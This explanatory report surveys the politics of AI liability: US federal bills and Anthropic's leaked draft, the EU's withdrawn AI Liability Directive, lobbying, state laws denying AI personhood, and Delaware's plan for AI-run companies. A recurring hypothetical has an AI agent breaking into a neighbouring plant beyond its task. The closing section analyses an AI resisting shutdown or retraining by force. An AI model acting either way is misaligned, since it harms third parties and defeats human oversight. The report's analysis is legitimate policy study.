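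Anthropic says the draft would not reduce what victims could collect. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, wrote that the text preserved "the role of state common law on liability" and that missing the blocking threshold would not absolve a company. If so, the plant's owner could still sue for negligence over a $200 million loss. His assurance does not clearly cover a new state statute making developers strictly liable, though he added that any ambiguity in the wording favoured the states. The critics objected mostly to how hard it would be to stop a model and said much less about damages.

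Hashim also complained that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. With state laws displaced, only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules. But he saw improvements over the FRONTIER Act, including good provisions on company security and ways to handle containment failures and automated AI research.

### Cimino's and Amodei's replies

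Cimino answered the critics within days in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that any preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". Anthropic would revise the draft bill, he said, to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down its models. He argued that courts should have a role because the power to halt a model could be abused. He also wrote that the damage threshold came from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider it.

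Cimino had compared the court procedure to existing emergency powers over workplace safety. Mowshowitz objected that under the workplace law the government can get a temporary order without notifying the company, so the company argues its case after the danger has stopped. He wanted the same for AI models, because some mistakes might be impossible to undo. He also thought that calling the text a partial draft was a poor defence, because a company that circulates a bill shows what it is willing to accept.

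The two men may also have disagreed about which powers the government would keep. Stanciuc reports that the draft barred any other agency or official from suspending a model, while Cimino said it did not replace national security powers or export controls. The question matters a good deal to Anthropic because the Commerce Department used export controls in June to force its models offline. Hashim believes this explains the draft, which he sees as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from a capricious government.

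Amodei gave a fuller explanation in December, in a long post that 凤凰网科技 translated. He wrote that several congressional offices had asked to see the framework in legislative language, and he told his team to go ahead. He did not read the result, because he did not regard it as a serious attempt to pass a bill. He took responsibility for two mistakes. The team had packaged the text so that it looked like a complete bill, and the preemption language was too broad.

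He defended the use of courts on different grounds from Cimino's. In his experience, an agency with unlimited power to block models may approve them casually because nobody makes it explain its decisions, whereas an agency that must justify itself to a court tends to be more rigorous, so a rule that sounds lenient could be strict in practice. This concern is reasonable, but it supports making the agency give reasons, not making it wait for a judge. Congress could let the Commerce Department halt a model for a week and require the department to defend the order in court before the week ended.

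Amodei also insisted that Anthropic advocates the same things in private as in public. The leaked draft gives outsiders a rare chance to check that claim by comparing a lab's confidential text with its stated position. Nobody has shown a large gap between the draft and the framework on disclosure, evaluators or thresholds. Amodei acknowledged a gap on preemption, which favoured the company and could have been either careless or deliberate.

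He now thinks federal law should mainly be a floor. He supports internal risk assessments, compulsory tests and audits, outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, a power to block dangerous models, and waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build more capable AI. He set out these five principles in an essay on November 30, as Democrats prepared to take control of Congress, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). They do not include liability to victims, although Anthropic supported a form of it in its 2024 letters on SB 1047.

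### Safety bills that leave stricter state laws alone

Three proposals for frontier AI law had emerged in Congress by early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none would preempt stronger state laws, and call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft, and Obernolte had not joined Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act.

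| Proposal | Sponsors | Who evaluates the models | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R), Don Beyer (D) | Government evaluators working inside the labs | Commerce Secretary can block a release; models must meet federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (D) | Independent organizations | No release of an advanced model without approval |
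| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan (D) | Independent organizations | Government can block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a lab's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. Its sponsors also promise civil penalties and emergency powers. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

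### Who would pay under the new liability bills

The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The cold-storage case fits closely, because nobody told the agent to break into the neighbouring plant and its owner had no contract with the lab. The owner would gain a great deal if the final text made this liability strict, but much less if it required proof of carelessness.

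The AI LEAD Act is instead based on product liability. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products, so the plant's owner would no longer have to show that the agent was a product rather than a service. But the owner would still have to prove a defect. Under the text on congress.wiki, proving a design defect would still require showing that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the design was "manifestly" unreasonable. If the owner proposed a permission check as the alternative, the lab might reply that the check would have made the agent useless for ordinary work.

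Each approach could reach cases that the other misses. If a criminal orders an agent to attack the plant, the SAFE AI clause might not apply, because at least the user intended the attack. The plant's owner could still argue under the AI LEAD Act that a reasonably designed agent would have refused the order. If an agent instead causes harm that no known design would have prevented, the AI LEAD Act would usually leave the victim uncompensated, while a SAFE AI clause without a fault requirement would make the lab pay.

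Trahan released a separate liability draft, the CLAIM Act, in October 2026. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead shift responsibility away from developers when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use AI in their work. According to PYMNTS, professionals would remain responsible for checking AI output, and developers would have to disclose their models' specifications. A patient harmed by bad AI advice might be able to sue the doctor but not the lab. The bill would probably not affect the cold-storage case, because the property manager was not using the agent to give professional advice.

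The SAFE AI draft could test Anthropic's motives. Amodei's five principles already match much of the draft, including evaluators inside the labs and control over the pace of development, but the draft's liability clause could expose Anthropic to very large damages.

Any bill that Congress has not passed by the start of January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced. Durbin is retiring, so the AI LEAD Act would need a new Democratic sponsor. The incoming Democratic majorities favour stronger rules, but President Trump could veto them, and his advisers have disagreed. In May 2026 David Sacks wanted little or no regulation, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted stricter controls on the most advanced models, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*.

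This could bring preemption back. Cimino observed that some members of Congress have deep reservations about any AI law that does not restrain either state or federal regulation. Supporters of the SAFE AI Act may therefore have to offer a ceiling on some state laws to get the last votes they need, probably late in the negotiations and in technical language. The most important detail for victims would be whether that ceiling spared only common-law claims or also state statutes that held developers liable without proof of fault.

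## Europe's abandoned AI liability directive

The European Union tried to settle some of these questions before Congress did. In September 2022 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published a draft AI Liability Directive. A directive tells the 27 member states what their own laws must achieve, and both the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, must approve it. The Commission withdrew the draft in 2025, before either body had approved it. A revised Product Liability Directive did pass, and member states have until December 9, 2026, to put it into national law.

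### Proving a case against a black box

The draft AI Liability Directive kept responsibility with people and companies, unlike the Parliament's 2017 idea of treating some robots as "electronic persons". It also kept fault as the basis of a claim, so victims would have had to show that someone had been careless. It was meant to make this easier when the AI system was a black box whose inner workings outsiders cannot follow.

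Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* gives the example of an AI system that discriminates against a job applicant. Suppose the system gives her a low score because of her ethnicity. The developer holds the evidence of any carelessness, such as the training data and test results. Even if she could prove that the data were poor, she would struggle to show that they, rather than something in her application, caused the low score.

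**Disclosure of evidence** would have dealt with the first difficulty. Under the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), the applicant would first have asked the developer or the employer for the records. If they refused, she could have gone to court for them, even before suing anyone, provided she had enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as figures showing that the system rejected equally qualified people from her ethnic group far more often. The court could then have ordered the company to hand over the necessary and proportionate evidence, while protecting its trade secrets. If she was suing the developer and it defied the order, the court would have presumed that it had breached the duty of care she was trying to prove.

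**A rebuttable presumption of causation** would have dealt with the second. A rebuttable presumption is something a court accepts as true unless the other side disproves it. The applicant would have had to establish three things:

1. The developer broke a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm (or the court presumed so because it withheld evidence).
2. The breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output.
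3. The output caused her loss.

The court would then have presumed that the breach led to the output. The developer might have rebutted this presumption by showing that a version trained on better data gave her application the same low score.

In one of the Commission's examples, which resembles the cold-storage case, a company breached a duty to limit where a system could operate, and the damage happened outside those limits. A court could then consider it reasonably likely that the breach had influenced what the system did. It could not have drawn that conclusion from a failure to file paperwork.

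But the plant's owner would have received less help than the job applicant. Courts could have ordered disclosure only about "high-risk" systems, a category in the EU's AI Act that includes recruitment tools but probably not an agent for cutting energy bills. For other systems, courts would have applied the presumption of causation only if they thought the link was excessively difficult to prove.

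Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), a legal analysis that broadly favours the proposal, finds other weaknesses. Victims might have struggled to show that a claim was plausible before seeing any of the evidence. The draft also excluded harm "caused by a human assessment" when the AI system had only made a recommendation. An employer that used AI to score a job applicant could therefore have argued that a human recruiter had made the decision to reject them. According to the analysis, judges could have avoided this exclusion if the recruiter had relied heavily on the score.

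### What businesses asked for in 2022

The Commission received 233 responses to a public consultation before it wrote the proposal. Consumer organizations, academics and individual citizens strongly supported strict liability combined with compulsory insurance. Most business respondents considered strict liability disproportionate. They, and especially the smaller firms, were more open to easing the burden of proof, but they warned against shifting all of it to defendants.

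The Commission chose rebuttable presumptions, which it called "the least interventionist tool", and cited businesses' negative feedback on stronger measures as one of its reasons. It left strict liability to a review five years after the directive took effect in national law. The Commission's written acknowledgement is unusually clear evidence that companies' objections influenced a liability proposal. It does not establish regulatory capture, since the Commission also believed that heavier liability would slow the spread of useful AI, and it may have been right.

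### Why the Commission withdrew it

In February 2025 the Commission listed the directive among proposals to withdraw, citing "no foreseeable agreement". It was one of 37 on the list, according to Table.Media's *Work program 2025* (2025), which called the move a surprise. LexisNexis reported that Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said some of the proposals had been stuck for years and the Commission had "serious doubts that they will progress this year".

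The directive had made little progress. Axel Voss, a centre-right German who was the Parliament's rapporteur (the member who leads its work on a bill), had worried that it overlapped with the new product liability rules. By July 2024, however, he thought those rules left enough "loopholes" to justify going ahead, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. That same month the Commission updated its text to match the final AI Act, and the Council of the EU circulated the new version to national delegations in *AI Liability Directive* (2024). The delay is also weaker evidence of deadlock than it looks, because Voss and some other lawmakers said they had wanted to take up liability once the AI Act was signed off, which happened only in 2024, according to Kroet (2025) in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*.

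Voss accused the Commission of choosing a "Wild West approach that only benefits Big Tech", as quoted by the law firm Wiggin. Civil society groups objected to the withdrawal in an open letter, and some member states also resisted it. Some members of the Parliament's consumer protection committee called the directive "unnecessary and premature", but the committee voted to continue work on AI liability. The Commission still confirmed the withdrawal in July 2025.

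Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, also justified the withdrawal by saying that member states would have applied the rules "in different ways". This is a fair criticism of a directive that left so much to national law. But the Commission had argued in 2022 that, without EU legislation, businesses and victims would face 27 different liability regimes, and withdrawing the directive left those differences in place. Virkkunen's point would better support replacing the directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state.

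Critics suspected that American pressure was behind the withdrawal. At a summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, US Vice President JD Vance criticized "excessive regulation" of AI in Europe, and he also met the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. eWeek (2025) noted that the withdrawal became public a day after the speech. Tiemo Wölken, a centre-left German member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission for documents about the decision and sued when it did not provide them, according to MLex's *EU lawmaker sues European Commission over AI liability, patents bills withdrawal* (2025). He said he had wanted to give the Commission a chance to clear up the rumours.

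Vance's speech is unlikely to have caused the withdrawal. The Commission adopted its work programme the day he spoke, as IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* records, and choosing the 37 proposals to drop would have taken time. Earlier pressure is a more plausible cause. *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), by LobbyControl, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that technology companies began using the Trump administration against EU digital rules as soon as it took office in January 2025. Later in February, Meta's Joel Kaplan said the company would seek Trump's help when it felt EU rules discriminated against it. His statement is good evidence of the strategy, but he made it after the withdrawal and was speaking about EU rules in general.

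The public documents support the Commission's claim that the directive was moving slowly, and they show that businesses had opposed stronger versions of it. The case that Washington or the large technology companies made the Commission abandon it still rests on timing and motive. The documents Wölken wants could change that if they show that someone raised the directive with von der Leyen or her staff before February 11.

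### What the revised Product Liability Directive covers

The revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The law firm Covington (2025), which advises companies on the new rules, expects more claims as a result. Manufacturers will be responsible for defects that arise after a sale while the product is still under their control, for example because they failed to provide a security update. Victims will be able to claim for psychological harm, lost data and property damage of any amount.

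The directive also contains versions of both tools from the abandoned proposal. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence and, where appropriate, to present it in an understandable form. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) calls this a significant change for countries whose courts have traditionally had little power to order disclosure. Courts may also presume that a product was defective, that the defect caused the damage, or both, if the victim shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

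If a health app told a patient to take a dangerous dose of insulin, she would be better off under this directive than under the withdrawn one, because she would not have to prove that the developer was careless. The job applicant would gain nothing, because the directive covers personal injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out the same gap for AI agents. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses a customer's money.

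The owner of the cold-storage plant would gain nothing either, because the directive excludes property used for business, and would still have to prove fault under national law. If the agent had also switched off the heating in a nearby house and burst its pipes, the householder could claim for the repairs. The abandoned directive covered any type of damage or victim, so it could have helped the plant's owner prove causation, though probably not get the lab's files.

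Manufacturers in many countries will have another defence, which applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Covington reports that by August 2026 nine member states, including Germany and the Netherlands, had opted to keep this defence, while Finland's draft law left it out. The defence could be valuable to AI labs, which often describe the science of testing their models as immature. A lab that used it successfully in Germany might avoid large damages that it would have to pay for the same flaw in Finland.

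### How many countries are ready

Only three of the 27 member states had finished writing the directive into national law by late summer 2026, according to Reed Smith.

| Progress by late summer 2026 | Number | Member states |
|---|---|---|
| Law adopted | 3 | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | 12 | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
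| First steps, no published draft | 7 | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | 5 | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed a law in the second week of October, according to the governing coalition's press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and the new rules apply to apps and AI systems from December 9. At least four countries have now adopted laws, and others with advanced drafts, such as Slovakia and the Netherlands, may have done so during the autumn. Austria will almost certainly be late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament on December 4, five days before the deadline.

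In a country that misses the deadline, victims generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. They will have to use the older national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. Even in countries that meet the deadline, the new rules cover only products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, so the old rules may still apply to a claim over older software.

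### Technology lobbying in Brussels

Technology companies now spend more on lobbying in the EU than companies in any other sector. LobbyControl's report counts companies and associations that declare at least €1 million a year. In May 2026 the 23 in the technology sector declared €73 million between them, 58% more than the sector's largest spenders declared in 2020. The financial sector declared €66.75 million and energy €52 million. Meta declared more than €10 million, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million.

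Total lobbying spending is much higher when smaller spenders are included. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) put it at €151 million in 2025, up from €97 million in 2021. The industry had the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists in Brussels, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. In the first half of 2025, technology companies and their associations reported 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the Parliament.

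No one could calculate those last two figures from American filings, which name only the chambers and agencies that a company contacted. The Commission publishes individual meetings between lobbyists and its commissioners or their staff, showing which company met which office, when, and on what subject. Using these records, the news service Table.Media calculated that companies accounted for 40% of meetings with commissioners' offices in 2025 and trade associations for 29%. Non-governmental organizations accounted for 16%, down from 22% under the previous Commission (The Good Lobby, 2026). A researcher could use the same records to check whether technology companies met with Virkkunen's office unusually often in the weeks before the withdrawal.

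EU law also lets people request internal documents from EU institutions, as Wölken did, though his lawsuit shows that the process can be slow. The US Freedom of Information Act, by contrast, does not cover Congress.

The European records also have serious faults. Companies declare their own spending, and LobbyControl complains that the register has too few staff to check the figures and no legally binding rules. It judged that at least 16 of the 189 organizations declaring €1 million or more had entered implausibly high amounts. The Parliament's records are harder to use than the Commission's. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear?* found that only slightly more than half of MEPs log meetings in a way that makes them easy to match with the register.

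The EU's lobbying register covers lobbying of EU institutions, while lobbying of a national government in its own capital falls under that country's rules. The Commission blamed the directive's failure on a lack of agreement, and national governments were among those who had to agree. If companies persuaded a few of those governments to hold out, EU records might not show it.

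## Who shapes the law on AI personhood and welfare

There is almost no public record of frontier labs influencing the laws on AI personhood. State legislators, religious conservatives, academics and a few smaller companies have done the most to shape these laws. The labs still have a lot at stake, because a law that made an AI system a legal person could change who pays for accidents and how a company may train its models.

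### Europe's "electronic persons"

The European Parliament took up the idea five years before the Commission proposed its AI Liability Directive. In a non-binding resolution on robotics in February 2017, it asked the Commission to consider creating a special legal status "in the long run" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". It also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, with limited liability for manufacturers, owners and users who paid into the fund. In the cold-storage case, the agent would have owed the $200 million, and an insurer or the fund would have had to pay it.

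In 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected to the proposed legal status for robots in an open letter to the Commission. They argued that the Parliament had overrated what robots could do, partly under the influence of science fiction. They also rejected the three existing legal models for the status. They said that a status modelled on that of human beings would give robots human rights, such as rights to dignity and pay, and that one modelled on companies or trusts would still require humans to direct or manage the robot. Some signatories told reporters that manufacturers would use the new status to escape responsibility.

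But manufacturers do not seem to have asked for electronic personhood. VDMA, a German engineering association whose members include Siemens and the robot maker Kuka, told Reuters in 2016 that the idea might make sense in 50 years but not in ten. The Commission never proposed the status, and in 2020 the Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

### Exclusion bills in twelve states

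American legislators have mostly tried to rule out AI personhood. Idaho passed the first law excluding it in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. It provides that AI, along with animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and Tennessee has since done the same. Legislators in eight more states have introduced similar bills.

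The newer bills focus on AI and are much more detailed. Wisconsin's AB 959 would have barred AI systems from marrying and declared that they are not conscious, according to AI Frontiers. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state". Under the bill, no AI system could be considered to possess "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". AI systems also could not marry, own property or serve as a company's officer, director or manager.

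HB 469 also contains liability rules, which could matter more to a lab than the clause on consciousness. The "owner or user who directed or employed" an AI system would be responsible for harm it caused. A developer would be liable only for negligence or for a defect in the system's design, construction or instructions. In the cold-storage case, the property manager would clearly be responsible but has only $30 million. The bill defines an "owner" as anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates" or otherwise exercises authority over an AI system, so the plant's owner could argue that the lab is also an owner. The lab would reply that it never directed or employed the agent on that estate. A court's ruling could decide who bears the other $170 million.

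State legislators continued to pursue bills denying AI personhood in 2026. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March, but AI Frontiers did not include Oklahoma in its September list of states that had enacted such a law. Also in March, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reported that Representative Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, was introducing a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot be a shield from criminal liability. Most sponsors of earlier bills were Republicans. In November, *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), a paper opposing AI personhood, still counted "at least four" states with explicit prohibitions.

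### Why sponsors introduced them

The most thorough study of these bills is *Denying Personhood to AI* (2026), by Austin Smith, Lucius Caviola and Heather Alexander. They identified four main motives: religious belief, keeping humans liable for harm, protecting children from chatbots, and opposition to the "rights of nature" movement, which seeks legal standing for rivers and forests.

That last motive explains why the older laws list AI with animals and the weather. In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights. Three months later Hunter Abell, a Republican legislator, introduced a bill against what he called "a radical, anti-development agenda", and the bill also covered AI.

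Tammy Nichols, who sponsored Idaho's bill, said that "we don't want our children to be inferior to artificial intelligences" (quoted in Kalantry, *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, 2025). She later told Kalantry that natural rights come from "human dignity and the Creator—not algorithms". North Dakota's law grew out of fears that digital systems would replace human government, according to Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023). When reporters asked Claggett how he could be sure that AI would never have experiences, he cited the doctrine of *imago Dei*, that only humans are made in God's image.

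Claggett also wanted to stop people from claiming "it wasn't me, the AI did it", according to AI Humanist's *What is a person?*. Oklahoma's sponsor, Cody Maynard, said in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that he wanted to prevent companies from shifting the blame for accidents onto AI. If he and Claggett mean what they say, the exclusion movement is partly an attempt to stop the labs from escaping responsibility.

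Many of the bills are nearly identical. Tony Rost found in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review) that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri use the same list of 11 prohibited categories and the same definitions, all copied from Utah's law. Smith, Caviola and Alexander found ample evidence of coordination between states, little input from experts on AI or consciousness, and virtually no organized opposition. They think the bills are premature, but anyone can check their claim about copied text by comparing the bills.

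Some groups might have opposed the bills. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) names the Sentience Institute, the AI Rights Institute and the United Foundation for AI Rights as supporters of AI personhood. But the only court challenge Rost mentions comes from an animal-rights group, the Nonhuman Rights Project, which argues that Utah's law violates the separation of powers. The case was pending in mid-2026.

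### No visible part for the labs

None of these accounts names a frontier lab that drafted, supported or opposed an exclusion bill. Press summaries of the labs' 2026 federal lobbying filings do not mention personhood or AI welfare. By contrast, reporters who looked into the six similar chatbot bills from early 2026 soon found signs of Google's involvement.

The labs could still have been involved, since a company can work through a trade association or speak privately to a committee's chair. Claggett chairs the Ohio House's technology committee, according to Pluribus News' *States want to clarify*, so he probably hears from technology companies often. But the sponsors shared political aims and could read each other's bills, which is enough to explain the copied text.

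The labs also had little reason to intervene. AI systems had no legal personhood before these laws, which mainly stop judges from recognizing it. A company content with that would not need to lobby for a bill that had enough support to pass 94 to 2.

### What a lab could gain or lose

Existing law lets a lab freely copy, retrain, sell, test and delete its models, because they are its property. Exclusion laws protect that arrangement. A law protecting AI welfare might restrict what labs can do with their models. It could forbid some training methods, make labs preserve models they no longer sell, or require an ethics board to approve distressing experiments, as one must for many animal experiments at US universities. Any of these could raise costs or delay a new model.

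A welfare law might also need someone to represent a model's interests. The developer would be an obvious candidate because it knows the model best, but it would have a serious conflict of interest because it sells the model. An early version of California's SB 1047 would have let a court order a lab to delete a model, and a lab acting as guardian could oppose such an order on the model's behalf. Rost warns more generally that companies could use claims about AI's moral status to resist regulation.

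A strict welfare law would burden some competitors more than others. It could shut out open-weight developers, who could not stop people from mistreating downloaded copies, even if the law's supporters cared only about the models. Some safety rules might have a similar effect.

Personhood could also save a lab a great deal of money by shifting liability to the AI system. In *Of, For, and By the People* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant accepted that a legislature could make a robot a legal person, but argued that people would use such robots to shield themselves from liability, and that victims might be left with claims against a defendant that could not pay.

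The table shows how their argument applies to the cold-storage case, with amounts in millions of dollars. It assumes that a jury finds both the lab and the manager careless, that the lab must cover whatever the manager cannot pay, and that the plant's owner collects the agent's money first.

| Status of the agent | Agent or its insurer pays | Manager pays | Lab pays | Plant's owner bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
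| Not a person | 0 | 30 | 170 | 0 |
| Person with $5M; lab and manager still liable | 5 | 30 | 165 | 0 |
| Person with $5M; lab and manager released | 5 | 0 | 0 | 195 |
| Person with no assets; lab and manager released | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Person with $200M of insurance; lab and manager released | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The danger to victims therefore comes from releasing the humans and companies from liability, which personhood does not require. But a lab would have a strong reason to ask for both, because it would save $165 million compared with existing law, even if it had to provide the agent's $5 million itself.

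Releasing the lab from liability would also weaken its reason to pay for safety tests, as the shield in Illinois's SB 3444 would have done. A $500,000 test that halved a 1% annual chance of the accident would prevent $1 million of damage a year on average. But a lab that could lose only the agent's $5 million would save just $25,000 a year and would probably skip the test.

Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive if insurers charged less for tested agents. Kalantry doubts this would work, because nobody yet knows how much harm AI systems can do, so nobody can say how much cover is enough. Courts could sometimes make the developer pay for the AI system's liabilities, but she notes that they seldom make owners pay even for the liabilities of ordinary companies. Victims would usually do better by suing the developer, which has more money than it would set aside for one agent.

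### Delaware's plan for AI-run companies

In June 2026 a Delaware state committee proposed a new kind of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), whose daily business an AI agent would manage. The company, not the agent, would be the legal person, but it could own property, take on debts, sue and be sued at the agent's direction. AI Frontiers points out that the exclusion laws do not address whether something that isn't a person can run a corporation. Ohio's HB 469 would address this by forbidding AI managers.

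*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a plan in which each AIC would have one owner, called a member, who must provide adequate capital. The member would not owe the company's debts unless they underfunded it or used it for fraud or a wilful violation of law. A committee of officials and outside experts would decide which companies could take part and could suspend them. The programme would end after 30 months.

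Suppose the property manager had set up an AIC with $5 million and let its agent run the estate. The plant's owner could collect the $5 million but might get nothing from the manager, who would have owed $30 million without the AIC. The result would depend heavily on whether a court thought $5 million was "adequate" for a company that runs heating and cooling systems. Ordinary company law shields a company's owner from the company's debts but not from liability for the owner's own carelessness, so the plant's owner could probably still sue the lab that built the agent for making it unsafe.

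This is the clearest case of industry influence on the legal status of AI, although it does not involve a frontier lab. John Nay runs Norm Ai, which makes AI agents for legal and compliance work and leads the partnership developing the rules for participating businesses. His co-author, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, is Delaware's secretary of state and would sit on the committee that admits companies. They argue that businesses will use autonomous agents whatever the law says, and that a registered company with logs and capital gives victims someone to sue. They also invite other companies that build agents to help develop the rules.

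Delaware has its own financial interest in the plan. Taxes and fees on companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the state's AI commission that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit". Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported that corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz was the main drafter and that it was unclear whether any large company or lobbying group had asked for the proposal. Governor Matt Meyer had replied "On it!" to an April social media post in which the billionaire Mark Cuban called for a state to let people form companies with AI agents.

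More may come out about who was involved. On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Meyer for documents on safety assessments and the industry's part in the plan (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). Comer fears that owners could escape liability, and the Berkeley law professor Andrew Baker has also called the liability shield too generous. In November, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) still described the measure as a proposal with a large unanswered question about transparency. Legislators do not expect to consider it until 2027.

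### How Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI treat the question

The labs have done more about AI welfare in their own policies than in legislatures. Anthropic hired Kyle Fish in 2024 as its first full-time researcher on the subject, according to Fortune (2025). In January 2026 it published a "constitution" describing the values and behaviour it wants from Claude, whose moral status it calls "deeply uncertain". Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 the same month, and *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle* describes how this differed from the way software companies normally replace old products.

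In October 2026 Anthropic banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, effective November 12. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reported that the ban applies only in extreme cases and does not cover ordinary frustration, dark themes in fiction, or research.

These policies probably require Anthropic to give up little. The ban restricts a few customers but not the company's own training methods, and Anthropic can withdraw it at any time. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) credits the company for the seriousness of its constitution but notes how quickly corporate principles can change. He writes that OpenAI had insisted for two years that advertising was incompatible with trustworthy AI, then announced personalized advertisements in January 2026.

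There is no public sign that Anthropic has asked a legislature for AI personhood, which it would have to do to use personhood as a liability shield. Amodei's five principles for federal law include nothing on AI welfare or legal status. In its 2024 letters on SB 1047, the company accepted that careless labs should be liable for catastrophes. Some critics suspect that talk of machine consciousness is a way to deflect oversight, but the evidence so far is more consistent with Anthropic taking the question seriously without wanting the law to settle it.

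Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has been the most prominent industry opponent of AI welfare. In an August 2025 essay, he warned that people would come to believe AI systems are conscious and then campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He wanted companies to build AI that "maximizes utility while minimizing markers of consciousness" (quoted in Willison, 2025). TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reported that he has since called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", arguing that a model that learns in training that its welfare matters would be very hard to control.

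Suleyman's position also suits Microsoft, which sells AI as a tool for office work and would gain nothing from customers worrying about whether it has feelings. But Fortune notes that companies have a commercial motive to build some of the features he warns about, since people tend to like a chatbot that seems to care about them. The neuroscientist Anil Seth agreed with Suleyman that companies should avoid AI that seems conscious, but disputed that such AI was inevitable, calling it "a design choice".

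OpenAI has been less definite. The 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, told models to treat their own consciousness as an open question and not to assert or deny it confidently. Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, wrote that year that the company wanted ChatGPT to be warm without presenting it as having an inner life. OpenAI replaced its popular 4o model in early 2026, although some users argued that this was cruel and violated the model's rights. Its caution about consciousness has so far left it free to manage its models as ordinary products.

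### Rights as a way to keep humans safe

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes the best-developed argument for limited personhood. It argues that advanced AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and bring tort claims, because these rights would give them a reason to live peacefully with humans. The argument applies to future systems that pursue their own goals and can plan strategically, not to today's chatbots, and it does not depend on AI systems having feelings.

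They use game theory to analyze what could happen if an AI system's goals conflict with ours. Humans can switch the system off or retrain it, and it might be able to resist by force. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1 instead of 3.

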